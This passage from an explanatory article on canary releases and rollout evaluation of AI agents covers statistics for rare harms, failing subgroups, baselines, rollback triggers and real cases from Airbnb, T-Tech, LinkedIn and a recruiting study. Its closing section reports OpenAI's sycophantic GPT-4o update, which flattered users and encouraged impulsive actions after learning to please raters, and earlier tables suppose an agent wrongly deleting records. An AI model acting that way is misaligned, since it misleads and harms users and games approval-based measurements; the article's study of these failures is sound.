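The same canary showed a clear drop in the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person, from 9.56 to 2.49 percent. But the share of conversations that actually went to staff hardly changed, from 8.56 to 8.20 percent. Airbnb's new assistant had mostly stopped making unnecessary offers. If the company had used those offers to measure staff workload, it would have greatly overestimated the reduction.

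### Harms that a canary will miss

A team that sees *n* runs without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. To show that an agent wrongly deletes a customer's records in fewer than one run in 10,000, the team therefore needs 30,000 runs without a wrongful deletion, which takes 300 days at 100 canary runs a day.

A canary of 3,800 runs would have only a 32 percent chance of including such a deletion (1 − 0.9999^3,800), and even then the team would discover the fault only after a customer had lost data. After the full release, with 10,000 runs a day, the agent would delete someone's records about once a day.

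Expert reviewers can catch mistakes that customers don't notice or report, but the same arithmetic applies. T-Tech's reviewers checked 722 parts of conversations and found critical errors in 0.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 1.6 percent. That was well below the company's limit of 5 percent, and the agent's tools were read-only. For an agent that can delete records, a possible error rate of 1.6 percent would be far too high.

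How much a team can rely on a canary depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Example | What a canary can do | Better protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and quickly noticed | The agent fails in 10 percent of runs instead of 2 percent | Detect it within days | The canary is enough if each failure is tolerable |
| Slightly more common than before | The agent fails in 3 percent of runs instead of 2 percent | Detect it after weeks | Offline tests and a larger canary |
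| Rare and irreversible | The agent deletes records once in 10,000 runs | Probably miss it | Remove the permission, delay deletion or require approval |
| Delayed | A failed cancellation appears on the next bill | Miss it if the team widens the release first | Check the billing system after each cancellation |
| Not measured | The agent gives harmful advice that users like | Miss it however long it runs | Expert testing and new measurements |

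### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose 90 percent of an agent's tasks are simple questions and 10 percent are billing disputes. The old release succeeds 80 percent of the time on both. The new release succeeds on 84 percent of the questions but only 60 percent of the disputes. Its overall success rate is

0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 60 = 81.6 percent.

The average has risen by 1.6 points, so a team that looked only at this number would release the new version to everyone. For every 10,000 tasks, the new version would successfully answer 360 more simple questions but successfully handle 200 fewer disputes. If a failed dispute costs a customer money and a failed question only wastes a minute of their time, the loss outweighs the gain. The team could use the new version for questions and keep the old one for disputes.

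Airbnb found a weakness of this kind before its canary, by running both assistants on the same recorded requests. The new assistant was better overall at choosing which reservation or listing a user meant, with 93.4 percent of choices correct compared with the old one's 91.3 percent. But in 6,945 cases, the old assistant had shown a reservation or listing and the new one had not chosen any. The new assistant's answer was fully correct in only 48 percent of these cases. Airbnb had deliberately accepted some of this loss because the old assistant often showed users the wrong reservation. By separating out these cases, the engineers could measure the loss and see what to work on next.

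LinkedIn reported separate results for questions and cancellations, and the gain for questions was almost twice as large. It did not break the results down by language or product, although it monitors the agent in more than 36 languages. An update that made the agent worse in one of the less-used languages would barely change the overall results.

### The cost of looking at slices

Slicing helps most when a large harm is concentrated in one group. In this example, the fall in billing disputes is much easier to detect than the change in the average, even though each slice has fewer runs than the whole. Detecting the fall from 80 to 60 percent takes about 80 runs of each release within the slice, which a canary with 100 runs a day collects in eight days. Detecting the overall rise from 80 to 81.6 percent takes about 9,500 runs of each release, or 95 days.

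It helps much less with very small groups. If disputes made up 1 percent of tasks, the same canary would need 80 days. Airbnb had this problem with French, where it could compare only 154 replies from the old assistant with 179 from the new one. The share of replies that sent users to staff after they asked for a person fell from 6.5 to 2.2 percent, but the 95 percent interval included no change. English had over 7,800 replies from each assistant, enough to show a smaller fall clearly. Seven other languages stayed on an older bot throughout, so the experiment provided no evidence about them. Airbnb plans to expand by region and language, so it can wait for such evidence before each step.

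Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. With 20 slices, a 5 percent threshold for each and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 20 and require a result that chance would produce only 0.25 percent of the time. The team would then need about 150 runs of each release, rather than 80, to detect the fall in disputes. LinkedIn used the less strict Holm correction for its three outcomes, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and easier ones to the rest.

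A team can limit this problem by choosing, before the release, a few slices where a failure would do the most harm. It can still look at other slices afterward, but it should test any unexpected drop further before treating it as a finding.

### Comparing an agent with the process it replaces

The measured improvement depends on the baseline. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tested another T-Tech agent, which carries out steps in the software that support staff use and hands over when it is uncertain. Compared with staff working alone, it cut their active time per customer by 39 percent, from 227 to 139 seconds. Compared with an existing chatbot and scripts, it cut the time by 16 percent, from 125 to 105 seconds. The two tests covered different customers, but a company that already has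 a good chatbot should expect a saving closer to 16 percent.

Nubank's figures lacked a randomized comparison between its agents and its staff. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports such a comparison from PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was interviewing applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applications to interviews by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to interviews by human recruiters. Applicants in a third group could choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

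| Outcome, as a share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about eight more people who were still employed after a month. In a survey, 48 percent of recruiters had predicted that fewer of the people interviewed by AI would stay, and only 13 percent had predicted that more would.

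The comparison is strong because it includes every application in each group, even those where the interview failed. The AI system broke down in 7 percent of the interviews with transcripts, and in another 5 percent the applicant refused to talk to an AI. A company that adopts the system will have the same failures, so leaving them out would have made the AI look better than it would be in practice.

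Measuring who stayed in the job also mattered because recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and might have judged those applicants more leniently. If they had simply lowered their standards, a smaller share of the people they made offers to would probably have lasted a month. The share was slightly higher, at 56 percent compared with 53 percent. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

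The experiment compared two hiring processes that differed in more than who conducted the interview. Human interviewers made the hiring decision themselves, while AI interviews went to a recruiter who had not met the applicant, which created a delay. Among people hired through remote interviews, the median time from first interview contact to the hiring decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. The AI reached applicants sooner, but the whole process still took a median of 22 days instead of 19. A team that measured only how quickly the agent conducted interviews would have missed the delay.

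PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser there after the study ended. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he thinks current voice AI is best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. The results are less informative about interviews for senior positions, or about agents that make the decision themselves.

A company that has already replaced its staff can't run such a comparison. Leaving a small random share of cases to human staff lets a company continue to measure the agent against them, and keeps them in practice for when the agent has to stop.

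### Deciding in advance when to roll back

People who have worked on a release for weeks may explain away a bad result, so the team should agree on rollback triggers before the canary starts. These are the measurements at which the team will return traffic to the old release.

Suppose the old release fails in 2 percent of runs, and the team decides to roll back if the canary has six or more failures in a day's 100 runs. If the new release also fails in 2 percent of runs, the chance of a rollback is 1.5 percent a day. If it fails in 10 percent, the chance is 94 percent on the first day, but if it fails in 3 percent, the chance is 8 percent a day. The trigger usually detects a large increase in failures within a day, but the team needs a longer comparison to detect a small one.

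False alarms also accumulate, and a release as good as the old one would have a 45 percent chance of setting off this trigger at least once in 38 days. LinkedIn's stricter thresholds address the same problem. But a needless rollback usually does little harm, so a team can accept more false alarms when deciding to stop a release than when deciding to widen it. A single case of irreversible harm, such as deleting the wrong customer's data, should be enough to stop the release.

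For each kind of customer problem, T-Tech tracks measures such as customer satisfaction and how often staff correct the agent's work or refuse to let it close a case. If one of these gets worse, the software turns off automatic actions for that kind of problem, and staff go back to approving the important steps. Their corrections then become training data for the next version. T-Tech doesn't turn on automatic actions for problems with too few examples to judge the agent reliably.

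Airbnb's new assistant had to meet fixed limits before release, such as at least 90 percent correct answers and no more than 1 percent bad ones. One version passed the checks on correctness and on whether the sources supported its answers, but failed a separate check for risky replies, so Airbnb did not expand it. A combined score could have hidden that failure.

Airbnb can also roll back only the part of the system that caused a problem. It updates a tool's definition at the same time as the prompt that uses it and the code that checks it, which reduces the risk of a mismatch like Knight Capital's.

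### The GPT-4o update that tested well

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 even though its early measurements had looked good. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update offline and with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

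A larger test with the same measurements would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate an agreeable answer more highly than a good one. The live test then used the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model, so a model that had learned to please people could score well because of that fault. The test needed at least one measurement that did not depend on users' approval, such as experts' grades of its replies to someone describing a reckless plan.

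The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem quickly, then on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while OpenAI was still collecting reactions. The rollback couldn't undo decisions that people had already made on the new model's advice.

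OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would let some users try new models early and give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns about the model's behavior, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the live test looks good.
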